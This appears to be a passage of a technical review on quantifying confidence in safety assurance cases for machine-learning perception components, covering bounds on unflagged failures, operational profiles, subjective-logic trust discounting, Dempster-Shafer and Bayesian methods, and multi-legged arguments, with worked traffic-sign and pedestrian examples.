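SMIRK's developers compared each test result with a separate limit, so their safety case doesn't show the combined effect of missed pedestrians, monitor errors and wrong labels. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) puts such figures into one inequality. This gives an upper limit on the probability that a network makes a dangerous error without warning the rest of the vehicle.

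### A target to meet and a duty to keep improving

Kläs and colleagues split the assurance case near the top into two branches with different acceptance criteria. They use one branch to argue that the failure probability stays below a fixed target at a stated confidence level, and the other to argue that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle from British law known as ALARP.

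ALARP and the target each make up for a weakness in the other. A network that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build at reasonable cost, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way. Such a network would satisfy ALARP but should fail the target. For a new kind of driver warning, the target may be lenient, because even an unreliable warning is better than none. Without ALARP, the developers could meet that target and leave cheap improvements undone.

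Training the network and analysing its errors support only the ALARP branch, because they improve the network without soundly measuring it. Tests on unseen data support only the target branch. The specification and the measures taken during operation support both. KI Absicherung left open whether an excellent labelling audit can make up for a recall two points below target, but under the two criteria it can't.

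Many quality measures have no natural threshold, such as the share of a network's neurons that a test suite should activate. For these measures, Kläs and colleagues use a stopping rule in which developers track the safety gain and cost of each further effort and stop when the gains no longer justify the cost. For example, a random search for better training settings continues as long as it finds reasonable improvements.

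The rule avoids arbitrary thresholds, but someone still has to decide what ratio of gain to cost is reasonable, and that may depend on the business case. The gains can also level off because the team is trying to improve the wrong thing. For SMIRK, the gains from tuning training settings would also have levelled off while the training data still included no one in work clothes. The fixed target limits the harm from this mistake, provided that the test data include such people.

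The target has to come from the vehicle's safety analysis. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a network that helps to warn pilots of no-entry signs on airfields. The safety assessment allows the warning to fail once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, which traces how component failures combine, to limit the network's misses to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight.

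Aviation standards set no such failure rates for ordinary software. Like that software, a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. Pai attributes the randomness to the environment, which determines how often each image occurs. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the network and its environment, and it can change even if the network stays the same.

### From missed stop signs to one bound

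Kläs and colleagues explain their calculation using the example of a network that detects stop signs in images from public streets in Germany. All their numbers are illustrative. The developers have to show with 99.99% confidence that the network misses a stop sign without marking its answer as doubtful in at most 0.2% of cases.

Let u be the upper confidence limit on the miss rate in the test. If the network misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop-sign images, u is at most the target of 0.002. A miss rate of 0.002 would mean 200 misses, but the limit is set lower to allow for chance.

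Let s be the share of uses outside the tested scope. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. No test set can represent everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. The bound B on the probability of an unflagged failure becomes

B = u(1 − s) + s

If s is 0.0005, u may be at most 0.0015. Experts have to estimate s, using fleet data on where cars drive and records of how often signs change. The value of s grows as the streets become less like the test set, so a bound calculated at release eventually becomes invalid.

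Two further quantities reduce the bound. The first, m, is the share of in-scope misses that a runtime monitor flags, again with an allowance for chance. If the monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, the developers may claim only 30%, not 42.5%. The second, g, is the share of out-of-scope uses that the car recognises. If half of these happen abroad and satellite positioning catches 99% of them, g is 0.495. The full formula is

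B = u(1 − s − m) + s(1 − g)

Wrong labels can make u too low. Let e be the share of test images with a wrong label. In the worst case, every wrongly labelled image is a real miss that the test counted as correct, so u + e replaces u.

| What the bound takes into account | Highest permitted u | Highest permitted u if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test misses only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
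| Also a monitor that flags 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the first row, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. In the second row, wrong labels and use outside the scope take up three quarters of the target even if the network misses no signs. If the experts had put s at 0.001 instead of 0.0005, none of the target would be left for misses, and no test result could satisfy it without a monitor.

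The formula needs two corrections. One is negligible: the monitor's share should apply only to in-scope use, which changes the bound by less than one in a million here. The other matters more. Kläs and colleagues let the monitor's 30% apply to the misses that wrong labels hide, although they measured it on the misses that the labels reveal. Without this credit the last entry in the table falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011. A slightly more cautious formula is

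B = u(1 − m) + e + s(1 − g)

### A pedestrian example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 50,000 independent encounters. The detector misses 60 pedestrians, and the monitor flags 30 of these misses. At 99.9% confidence, the miss rate is at most u = 0.00176, and the monitor flags at least a fraction m = 0.30 of misses. An audit finds that at most 0.05% of labels are wrong. Experts estimate that the car leaves its scope in at most 0.1% of encounters, and that its map and rain sensor detect at least 40% of these departures.

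| Source of unflagged failures | Calculation | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that the labels reveal | 0.00176 × 0.70 | 0.00123 |
| Misses that wrong labels hide | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |
| Unrecognised use outside the scope | 0.00100 × 0.60 | 0.00060 |
| Total | | 0.00233 |

The developer can claim that unflagged failures occur in at most one in about 430 encounters. A plain test report would have given a rate of 30 in 50,000, or one in 1,667.

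The test misses are the largest item, but more testing lowers the bound slowly. With ten times as many encounters and the same proportions, the total falls by a fifth, to 0.00187. Checking the labels until only 0.01% are wrong lowers it almost as much, to 0.00193, without any new filming. If the experts have underestimated use outside the scope by a factor of five, the correct total is 0.0047, about twice the calculated one, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

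A better detector also leaves fewer misses for testing the monitor. If the detector had missed only 20 pedestrians and the monitor had again flagged half of them, the developer could claim only 18% for m.

*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows how the label check can support the ALARP branch. A program flags traffic-sign images with suspicious-looking labels, and people check and correct those labels. The remaining error rate then belongs in the target branch as e. Developers usually estimate this rate from how often annotators disagree, which misses the errors that all of them make.

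### What the confidence level assumes

The formula adds the chances of separate kinds of failure, so it holds even if misses, monitor errors and wrong labels tend to occur together. It is less sensitive to dependence between errors than the stopped-car calculation, which multiplied the chances of misses in successive frames.

Kläs and colleagues don't deduct the confidence lost by combining the limits. If u and m are each right with 99.9% confidence, both are right with at least 99.8%. The loss is harmless here, but four inputs at 95% each would guarantee only 80% confidence that all are right. The experts' estimate of s has no statistical confidence level, and Kläs and colleagues ask only that it be pessimistic enough.

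The confidence limit u also assumes that test images are independent, but images of the same sign may be no more independent than video frames of one pedestrian. The German traffic-sign benchmark contains about 30 images of each sign, and at that ratio 100,000 images show only about 3,300 signs. If each sign counts as one independent sample, n is about 3,300. At 99.99% confidence the 3/n rule becomes 9.2/n, so even with no misses u would be 0.0028, which is above the stop-sign target of 0.002.

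Measurements on this benchmark support this concern. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combined a network's answers over ten images of the same sign. When they multiplied the images' error probabilities, which would be valid if the errors were independent, the result was far too optimistic at almost every level of certainty.

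Groß and colleagues did better with an uncertainty wrapper, a monitor that treats the network as a black box. A decision tree sorts each input by conditions such as darkness, haze and motion blur, and by how well the network's recent answers agree. Every branch ends in an upper limit on the error probability, calculated from separate data. In the bound by Kläs and colleagues, m would be the share of misses for which this limit is high enough to trigger a warning.

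For 65.9% of the test cases, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. That is a good result for a network that was wrong on 7.9% of single images. The bound is still more than three times the stop-sign target, although it covers every confusion between signs, not only missed stop signs. The guarantee also assumes that the data points are independent, but they came from 392 filmed approaches, each of which Groß and colleagues reused 28 times with different artificial weather and dirt.

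### Dividing the input space into cells

Kläs and colleagues use a single miss rate for everything inside the scope. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate a failure probability for each:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. λᵢ is the probability that it misclassifies an input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into that cell. The weights Opᵢ together form the operational profile, a description of how often each input occurs in use.

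Dong and colleagues make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two recorded inputs of different classes, so that everything in a cell should have the same correct answer. They estimate the weights from recorded data, smoothed so that places between the recorded points also get some weight. To find λᵢ, they feed the network random inputs from the cell and count its errors. The method therefore makes robustness, which KI Absicherung tested as a separate insufficiency, part of a failure probability.

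This works for points on a square, which Dong and colleagues divide into 62,500 cells, but a camera image has far too many dimensions to divide this way. For images, they first compress each picture to a few numbers, estimate the weights in that compressed form, and then test only the neighbourhoods of a sample of recorded images.

| Data and network | Errors on test data | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
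| Points from a Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Small colour photographs, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs, training on manipulated images | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The estimates of λ for the points are suspiciously low. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent actual use, so λ should be about the same as the test errors. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, but their treatment of empty cells probably contributes. A cell without recorded data has no known correct answer, so they use the answer the network gives most often there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse points.

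For images, the method skips regions with no data, so a man behind a mattress adds nothing to λ unless the data already contain a similar picture. Kläs and colleagues handle unknown inputs more safely by counting everything outside the tested scope as a failure. They also require test data that the network has not seen. The digit estimate uses 70,000 images, the size of the whole dataset, so it seems to include the 60,000 used to train the network.

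In the photograph experiment, the network trained on manipulated images made almost twice as many errors on ordinary test images, but its λ was more than two thirds lower, so it looks safer once the robustness evidence is included. Whether it is safer in practice depends on whether real cameras produce disturbances like the simulated ones. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which describes random noise better than rain or low sun.

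The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. Training on manipulated images lowered its estimated failure probability. For a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, the same training reduced average precision, a combined score for finding and classifying objects, from 0.99 to 0.80, and the method showed that such training can make a detector less reliable. In a third study, of a hospital tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, the method's estimate was about the same as one from 100,000 random samples. None of the three studies reports a network meeting a target set in advance. The method covers only classification, so box placement, timing and tracking still need separate arguments.

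### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Errors in the weights pass straight into the result. If a share δ of all encounters belongs to situation i and not, as assumed, to situation j, the failure probability changes by

δ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

The detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear scenes and 20% in rain at dusk, so for each percentage point by which developers underestimate the share of rain, the overall miss rate is 0.19 points higher than they calculated. The same error between two situations in which the detector performs equally well would have no effect, so developers should focus on estimating how often it will face the situations where it performs badly.

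Without a separate failure rate for each situation, the worst case is that the detector never fails in situation j and always fails in situation i. The frequency error can then add as much as δ to the failure rate, just as a share s of use outside the scope can add as much as s. To support a target of 0.2% on this basis, the assumed frequencies must be right to within 0.2 percentage points in total, which few developers can claim for a city.

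Dong and colleagues calculate a margin for uncertain weights, but they treat the errors in all cells as independent, which they concede is hard to justify. With 10,000 equally frequent cells, each with an uncertainty of one percentage point in its failure probability, independent errors would largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of 0.01 points in the total. If one cause, such as a poor response to wet asphalt, shifted all cells together, the uncertainty would remain one point. The margin also covers only the error in estimating the distribution from which the data were recorded, not the error from recording them in the wrong city.

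*CUBICS* uses broader divisions that people can name, such as rain at night with strong wind. It estimates the failure probability for each situation and adds these estimates together, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Developers can check these frequencies against weather records, which they can't do for cells defined by pixel values. However, this approach requires a stronger assumption, that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation. But a person in rain at night may carry an umbrella or a mattress, and the detector may not detect people equally well in both cases.

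### Evidence that has no rate

Kläs and colleagues require test data to be unseen, representative and correctly labelled, but only the correctness of the labels enters their bound as a number. They leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work, so the argument that the test images represent German streets remains qualitative, although every figure taken from those images depends on it.

The calculation also does not account for mistakes in the specification. If the labelling instructions exclude the man with the mattress, leaving him unlabelled is not a labelling fault, so e can be zero even though the detector misses him.

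Out-of-distribution monitors probably reduce the risk, but developers cannot measure how many unfamiliar scenes a monitor catches without a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody has. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using such monitors but consider it questionable to reduce the failure bound because of them. A team that worked only towards the target would have no reason to install one, but the ALARP criterion requires it if the cost is reasonable.

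## Traffic-sign recognition and the discounting of test scores

Kläs and colleagues' calculation leaves out the judgement of how well the test images represent the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector and shows how many such judgements an ordinary assurance case contains. Hawkins also helped to develop AMLAS, which divides the work in much the same way as ISO/PAS 8800.

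### Work products without weights

The detector finds signs in images from a car's camera on British roads, and Hawkins concentrates on stop signs. Each phase of development contributes a fragment of the safety argument and produces documents, datasets and test reports, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls "work products".

| Phase | Main work products | Content for the sign detector | What the fragment adds |
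|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the possible inputs, safety requirements | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position | What this vehicle needs from the network |
| Network requirements | Performance and robustness requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 at all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Why these requirements cover the safety requirements |
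| Data | Data requirements, datasets, checks | About 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign | Why the data are good enough |
| Training | Development log, trained network | A YOLO detector that starts from the network of a self-driving truck | Why the developers chose this network |
| Verification | Verification report | Independent images, some combining fog, low light and obstruction | Whether the network meets its requirements |

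An assessor can trace the verification result back to the robustness requirement, then to the 95%, and then to the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis permits. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the work products are, and several are debatable.

The images come from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins removes the signs that don't apply in Britain and accepts the camera because it has comparable characteristics and the same resolution. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add artificial ones with rain made by generative AI and check a random sample. In verification, the network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This was meant to show that the network copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, but 0.5 is a setting in the image software, and Hawkins doesn't convert it into metres of visibility.

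The required score is also hard to relate to the safety requirement. Mean average precision combines how well a detector finds, classifies and places objects. A detector that found 92% of stop signs and never raised a false alarm would score 0.92, which would meet the network requirement but not the safety requirement's 95%. Hawkins states that developers have to justify the threshold but doesn't include the justification. The example also doesn't provide a way to measure how much any of these weaknesses should count.

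### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose such a measure. They use subjective logic, a calculus by Audun Jøsang that keeps evidence against a claim apart from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim has three parts, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures in a test, they are

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

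uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W, usually 2, determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as data come in. Without any data, uncertainty is 1. After 9 successes in 10 trials, belief is 0.75, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty 0.17. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the success rate is the same but uncertainty is only 0.002.

Anyone who needs a single number has to decide what share of the uncertainty to count toward the claim. This share is the base rate a, normally 0.5, and the expected value is belief + a × uncertainty.

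Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible every possible success rate p is. Its height is proportional to

p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1), with α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W

With the usual values, α is r + 1 and β is s + 1. The curve is flat without data and becomes a narrow peak as data accumulate. Developers can find the range that contains 95% of the area and use its lower end as a conservative estimate.

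Up to this point, subjective logic is ordinary statistics in different terms. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* presents a way to revise such opinions while a car is driving, and points out that the expected value, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession. Beyond this, subjective logic adds a set of rules for combining opinions.

### Discounting a score of 980 out of 1,000

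The rule that Herd and Burton rely on is trust discounting. If t is the belief that the test data are sound, the opinion from the test changes as follows:

new belief = t × belief

new disbelief = t × disbelief

new uncertainty = 1 − t + t × uncertainty

For a detector that recognises 980 of 1,000 signs, a belief of 0.9 in the data has a drastic effect:

| | Test alone | Discounted by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
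| Belief | 0.978 | 0.880 |
| Disbelief | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| Expected recall | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Lower end of the 95% range | 97% | 79% |

The discounted opinion is as uncertain as one from a test with 18 images. More testing wouldn't help, because a belief of t in the data limits the evidence to the equivalent of 2t/(1 − t) trials. Raising t from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the lower end to almost 95%. The formula is therefore a reason to work on the data rather than run more tests, much as wrong labels were in the bound by Kläs and colleagues.

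An excellent labelling audit can keep the score from falling but can't raise it. Herd and Burton want to study separate rules for evidence that strengthens a measurement.

It is less clear what a belief of 0.9 in the data means. It could mean the data cover 90% of the situations on the road. Recall is then at least 97% in those situations and unknown in the rest, so overall it is at least 0.9 × 97%, or 87%. Or it could mean there is a 10% chance that the whole dataset is worthless. A worthless dataset would leave every recall equally likely, so the overall chance of a recall below 25% would be 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%, and the 95% range would start at 25%. The 79% in the table matches neither reading. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check how well the discounted distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

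Discounting also doesn't account for whether a test score is too high or too low. If the annotators overlooked the same faded signs as the detector, the measured recall is too high, but discounting makes the score more uncertain and even slightly lowers the disbelief. Kläs and colleagues applied a stricter rule for use outside the tested scope. That rule corresponds to a base rate of 0, which gives an expected recall of 88% instead of 93.1%.

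### The construction-sign experiment

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network for a highway pilot, which drives the car on motorways and has to hand back control at roadworks. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the German traffic-sign benchmark. The test images included 480 of construction signs, and the network recognised 470 of them, a recall of 98%.

They then discounted this test score for calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence scores match its actual hit rate. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome. A correct answer with a confidence score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one with 0.6 adds 0.16. The average for construction signs was 0.004, which is good. Finally, they assumed various values for how much of the operational design domain the dataset covers.

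Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* describes the same experiment with slightly different figures:

| What the conservative estimate takes into account | Herd and Burton | Fraunhofer IKS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (measured recall) | 98% | 98% |
| Number of test images | 95.6% | 96% |
| Also calibration | 94% | about 95% |
| Also 99% coverage | 91% | not given |
| Also 90% coverage | 70% | not given |

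The difference is too large to come from rounding. Herd and Burton describe their ranges as 95% ranges, but a recalculation shows that they are 99% ranges. The 95% ranges start at 96.2% before calibration and 95.2% after it, in line with Fraunhofer's figures. The uncertainty printed in the calibration opinion is also wrong. It is given as 0.0002, but the formula gives 2/482, or 0.004. With the correct value, the calibrated estimate is about 94% after all.

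Calibration probably does not belong in this calculation. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the count of hits and misses, but that count comes from comparing the network's answers with the labels, so it already includes every misclassification. A network that recognised the same 470 signs with a score of only 0.6 each would have the same recall, yet the discount would reduce its evidence to the equivalent of about ten images. If later software discards uncertain detections, low scores do matter, and developers should measure recall after that step.

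Sample size has a larger effect than it appears from the table. At the benchmark's ratio of about 30 images per sign, the 480 images probably show only about 16 different construction signs. If each sign counts as one trial, even a network that recognised all 16 would have a conservative recall of only about 80%. Accounting for dependence between images therefore lowers the conservative recall by more than ten points, compared with one or two for calibration.

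The coverage values are assumptions. Herd and Burton suggest measuring coverage as the share of combinations of conditions that appear in the data. Their example list of times of day, weather and road surfaces allows up to 960 full combinations, and 480 images could show at most half of them. Covering every pair of conditions is a more realistic aim, but a dataset that does so can still lack a dangerous combination of three.

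### From a test score to a safety contract

In a second experiment, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, extended the method from a single score to a safety contract. The contract's guarantee is that the function misses no construction signs, and its assumption is that the camera works within its specified range. The calculation follows the law of total probability:

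P(guarantee) = P(assumption holds) × P(guarantee if it holds) + P(assumption fails) × P(guarantee if it fails)

Herd and colleagues replace each probability with an opinion. For the case in which the assumption holds, they base the opinion on a test with 500 hits and 10 misses. For the case in which it fails, they assume complete uncertainty, because the example includes no information about a safeguard. The example has no measurements of the camera either, so they translate the expert judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075.

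The result is an expected value of 98% and a conservative estimate of 89.6%. The expected value is too high. The assumption has an expected value of 91%, the test has one of 97.9%, and complete uncertainty counts as 50%, so the law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6%. The discrepancy arises because the deduction rule calculates a new base rate, here 0.98, which counts nearly all of the uncertainty in favour of the claim. With the usual base rate of 0.5, the conservative estimate would be about 80%, but a reader who saw only the final figure would not know how much it depended on the base rate.

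### Dempster-Shafer theory and Bayesian networks

Dempster-Shafer theory, an older relative of subjective logic, assigns belief to sets of possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain it with a signal light. An observer in fog might assign 0.6 to red, 0.1 to yellow, 0.2 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any colour". The belief in red is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in "yellow or green", is 0.9. Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. Lotfi Zadeh pointed out decades ago that this can go badly wrong. If one camera assigns 0.99 to red and 0.01 to yellow, and another assigns 0.99 to green and 0.01 to yellow, the combined result is that the light is certainly yellow. Jøsang defends the rule by arguing that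 people apply it to situations it doesn't fit. Subjective logic avoids this result by offering a choice of rules, but the analyst has to pick the right one.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show how variables influence one another, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. For example, a developer might be 90% sure that the test data represent the road. If they do, the developer gives a detector that has passed its tests a 95% chance of meeting its target, and if they don't, a 40% chance. The detector's overall chance of meeting its target is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%. The network also works backwards, so if the detector misses its target, the probability that the data were representative falls from 90% to 43%. It can link two test reports to the same dataset, so that doubt about the data affects both. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this advantage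 disappears when software generates the network from the assurance argument, because such arguments don't show which claims depend on a common cause. Unlike an opinion, the 90% also looks the same whether it comes from a thorough audit or a guess.

### Counterexamples to nine techniques

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. Five techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced a technique's published example and then changed it in ways that should have had a predictable effect. Nine techniques gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way because two had no reproducible example and the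 third's example was unsuitable for variation.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that the developers have dealt with each. A Dempster-Shafer technique rates the support for the claim that the system is safe at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with strong evidence to the contrary, the rating fell only to 0.77. When they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the rating dropped to 0.08. The rating depended far more on how the analyst divided the hazards than on whether one of them was uncontrolled.

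In a Bayesian-network technique, confidence that the list of hazards was complete had very little effect on confidence in safety. Reducing confidence in completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Trust discounting avoids this kind of masking. If the belief in the data is close to zero, nearly the whole opinion becomes uncertainty, whatever the test score. But the result depends on how analysts divide up their doubts, and unless they adjust for this, those who look harder for problems keep less of their evidence. A team that lists one doubt about its data and discounts by 0.99 keeps the equivalent of up to 198 trials, while a more careful team that lists ten doubts, each with a discount of 0.99, keeps up to 19.

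Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques work. The best evidence came from an experiment in which 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 points, and when students judged the same argument twice, their two judgements differed by almost as much. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters. Most of the papers didn't specify how much confidence is enough to release a system.

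Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should base a release decision on these techniques without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, though they do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. This standard is reasonable, and developers have to meet the same one for the detector itself. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts reach similar results and whether low confidence goes with more accidents.

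### Subjective inputs

A belief of 0.9 in the data is usually subjective, unlike the test counts. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that readers can't tell from a number how anyone arrived at it. Once the number enters a calculation, the strength of the knowledge behind it is lost.

They propose to rate every basic claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy, or if the claim is treated as an assumption that someone can reliably control. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain, so is the conclusion. An unresolved question about the artificial rain would therefore leave the top claim about Hawkins's traffic-sign detector uncertain.

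Hafver and colleagues mention that their rule has a numerical version, in which P(C) is the probability of the conclusion, P(A) that of the supporting argument and P(B) that of the justification:

P(C) = P(A) · P(B) + 0.5 · (1 − P(B))

This equals the expected value after trust discounting with a base rate of 0.5, and they warn against using it because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. Their own method is too coarse to help developers decide which doubts to work on first, because it treats small and large ones alike. Nobody has yet tested it on a real case.

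### How much work the numbers take

Graydon and Holloway doubted that analysts could apply the techniques to full-sized arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026) made the first estimate of the effort required in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They modelled an argument as a regular tree, with dimensions based on six published cases, and counted the decisions an analyst would have to make. The typical tree has ten levels of claims and about 350 elements, including 132 items of evidence.

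Diemert and Weber compared a Bayesian network, a Dempster-Shafer method and their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels from "reject" to "certain". In the average case, software supplies default settings for four out of five steps in the argument. They allowed five minutes for each decision about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a step.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
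|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Two or three days would be a small part of the work in a safety case. The comparison between methods is less informative because, as Diemert and Weber acknowledge, they chose the times by intuition. Rating the evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 or 14 hours for Certus and the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long, mainly because analysts rate each item on two scales and Diemert and Weber allow five minutes for each rating. If both ratings together took five minutes, the total would be 15 hours, only one or two more than for the other methods.

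The model also omits the hardest part, which is justifying the belief values. An analyst can assign a dataset a belief of 0.9 within five minutes, but defending that figure to an assessor may take an audit of the labels and weeks of work.

### Replies to the critics

Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of the counterexamples but argue that they result from relying too heavily on a single number. In their approach, reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and look for reasons it might fail before they calculate probabilities. An argument with one uncontrolled hazard among 21 would fail the logical check, so reviewers would not consider its high average. A related approach measures confidence by counting how many of the possible reasons for failure the developers have eliminated.

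They also use different formulas for different kinds of step. In the example with the incomplete hazard list, they multiply 90% confidence in the individual hazards by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in completeness falls from 99.9% to 85%, the result falls from 89.9% to 76.5%, which is far more plausible than a change of a few points. However, much of this reply depends on the reviewers' yes-or-no judgement. Reviewers would surely reject a claim with 5% confidence, but they might accept one with 80%, and averaging it with 20 stronger claims could still hide its weakness.

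*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) keeps subjective logic and tries to give every part of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram a precise numerical meaning. It assigns an opinion to each goal, assumption and item of evidence, and a rule to each link. If a goal needs all of its sub-goals, the rule corresponds to a logical "and", so one refuted sub-goal refutes the goal, however strong the others are. This removes the masking that Graydon and Holloway found. Other rules cover alternatives where any one is enough, and separate sources of evidence for the same claim.

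Every link also needs an explicit justification consisting of two opinions, one on how likely the conclusion is if the premise holds and one on how likely it is if the premise doesn't. For the BSI example, developers would have to say how strongly a score of 0.90 on German images supports the claim about British roads. Under the method's conditional reading, an assumption such as a clean camera stays attached to the goal and everything above it, so nobody can forget it further up.

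In the paper's small example, each link has a belief of 0.95 that the conclusion follows. Perfect evidence then gives a belief of 0.86 in the top goal, and mixed evidence, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, gives 0.74. The result still depends on how many steps the analyst divides the argument into. In a chain of ten such links, the height of Diemert and Weber's typical tree, perfect evidence would give a belief of only 0.60. Combining the ten steps into three would raise this to 0.86, with no new evidence about the detector.

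The paper names two further problems. First, analysts have to supply more conditional opinions as the argument grows, and they often lack data for cases where a premise is false. Second, the rules for "and", for alternatives and for adding up evidence assume that each opinion comes from a separate body of information. Recall, calibration and robustness results for one traffic-sign network often come from the same images, so treating them as independent makes the combined evidence look stronger than it is.

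## How much a second line of evidence adds

Developers and assessors usually trust a detector more if two kinds of evidence support it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether both kinds could be wrong for the same reason, as recall and robustness results could be if they come from the same images.

### Two legs for one claim

Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged when it has separate lines of support. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used such an argument for its protection software. One leg covered how the software was developed, and another covered analysis and tests of the finished product. The idea resembles hardware redundancy, where a second channel takes over if the first fails.

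*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) was an early attempt to calculate how much a second line of evidence adds. In its example, a program handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the demands are typical of real use, this gives 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If there is a 1% chance that the demands aren't typical, the doubt rises from 1% to about 2%, and no amount of further testing can bring it below 1%.

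A second leg that rests on different assumptions can. Let a be the doubt that a leg leaves when its assumptions hold, and r the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count the claim as false if both sets of assumptions are, and give no extra credit if both are true. The remaining doubt is then at most

a(1 − r) + r

With a at 10%, and a 10% chance that any one leg's assumptions are false, the results are:

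| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One leg | 81% |
| Two legs, 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false | 89.1% |
| Two legs, 5% chance | 85.5% |
| Two legs, 10% chance (they always fail together) | 81% |

The 1% in the second row assumes independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely, because a team that finds one false assumption has reason to think it has misunderstood the system in other ways too.

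### Littlewood and Wright's model

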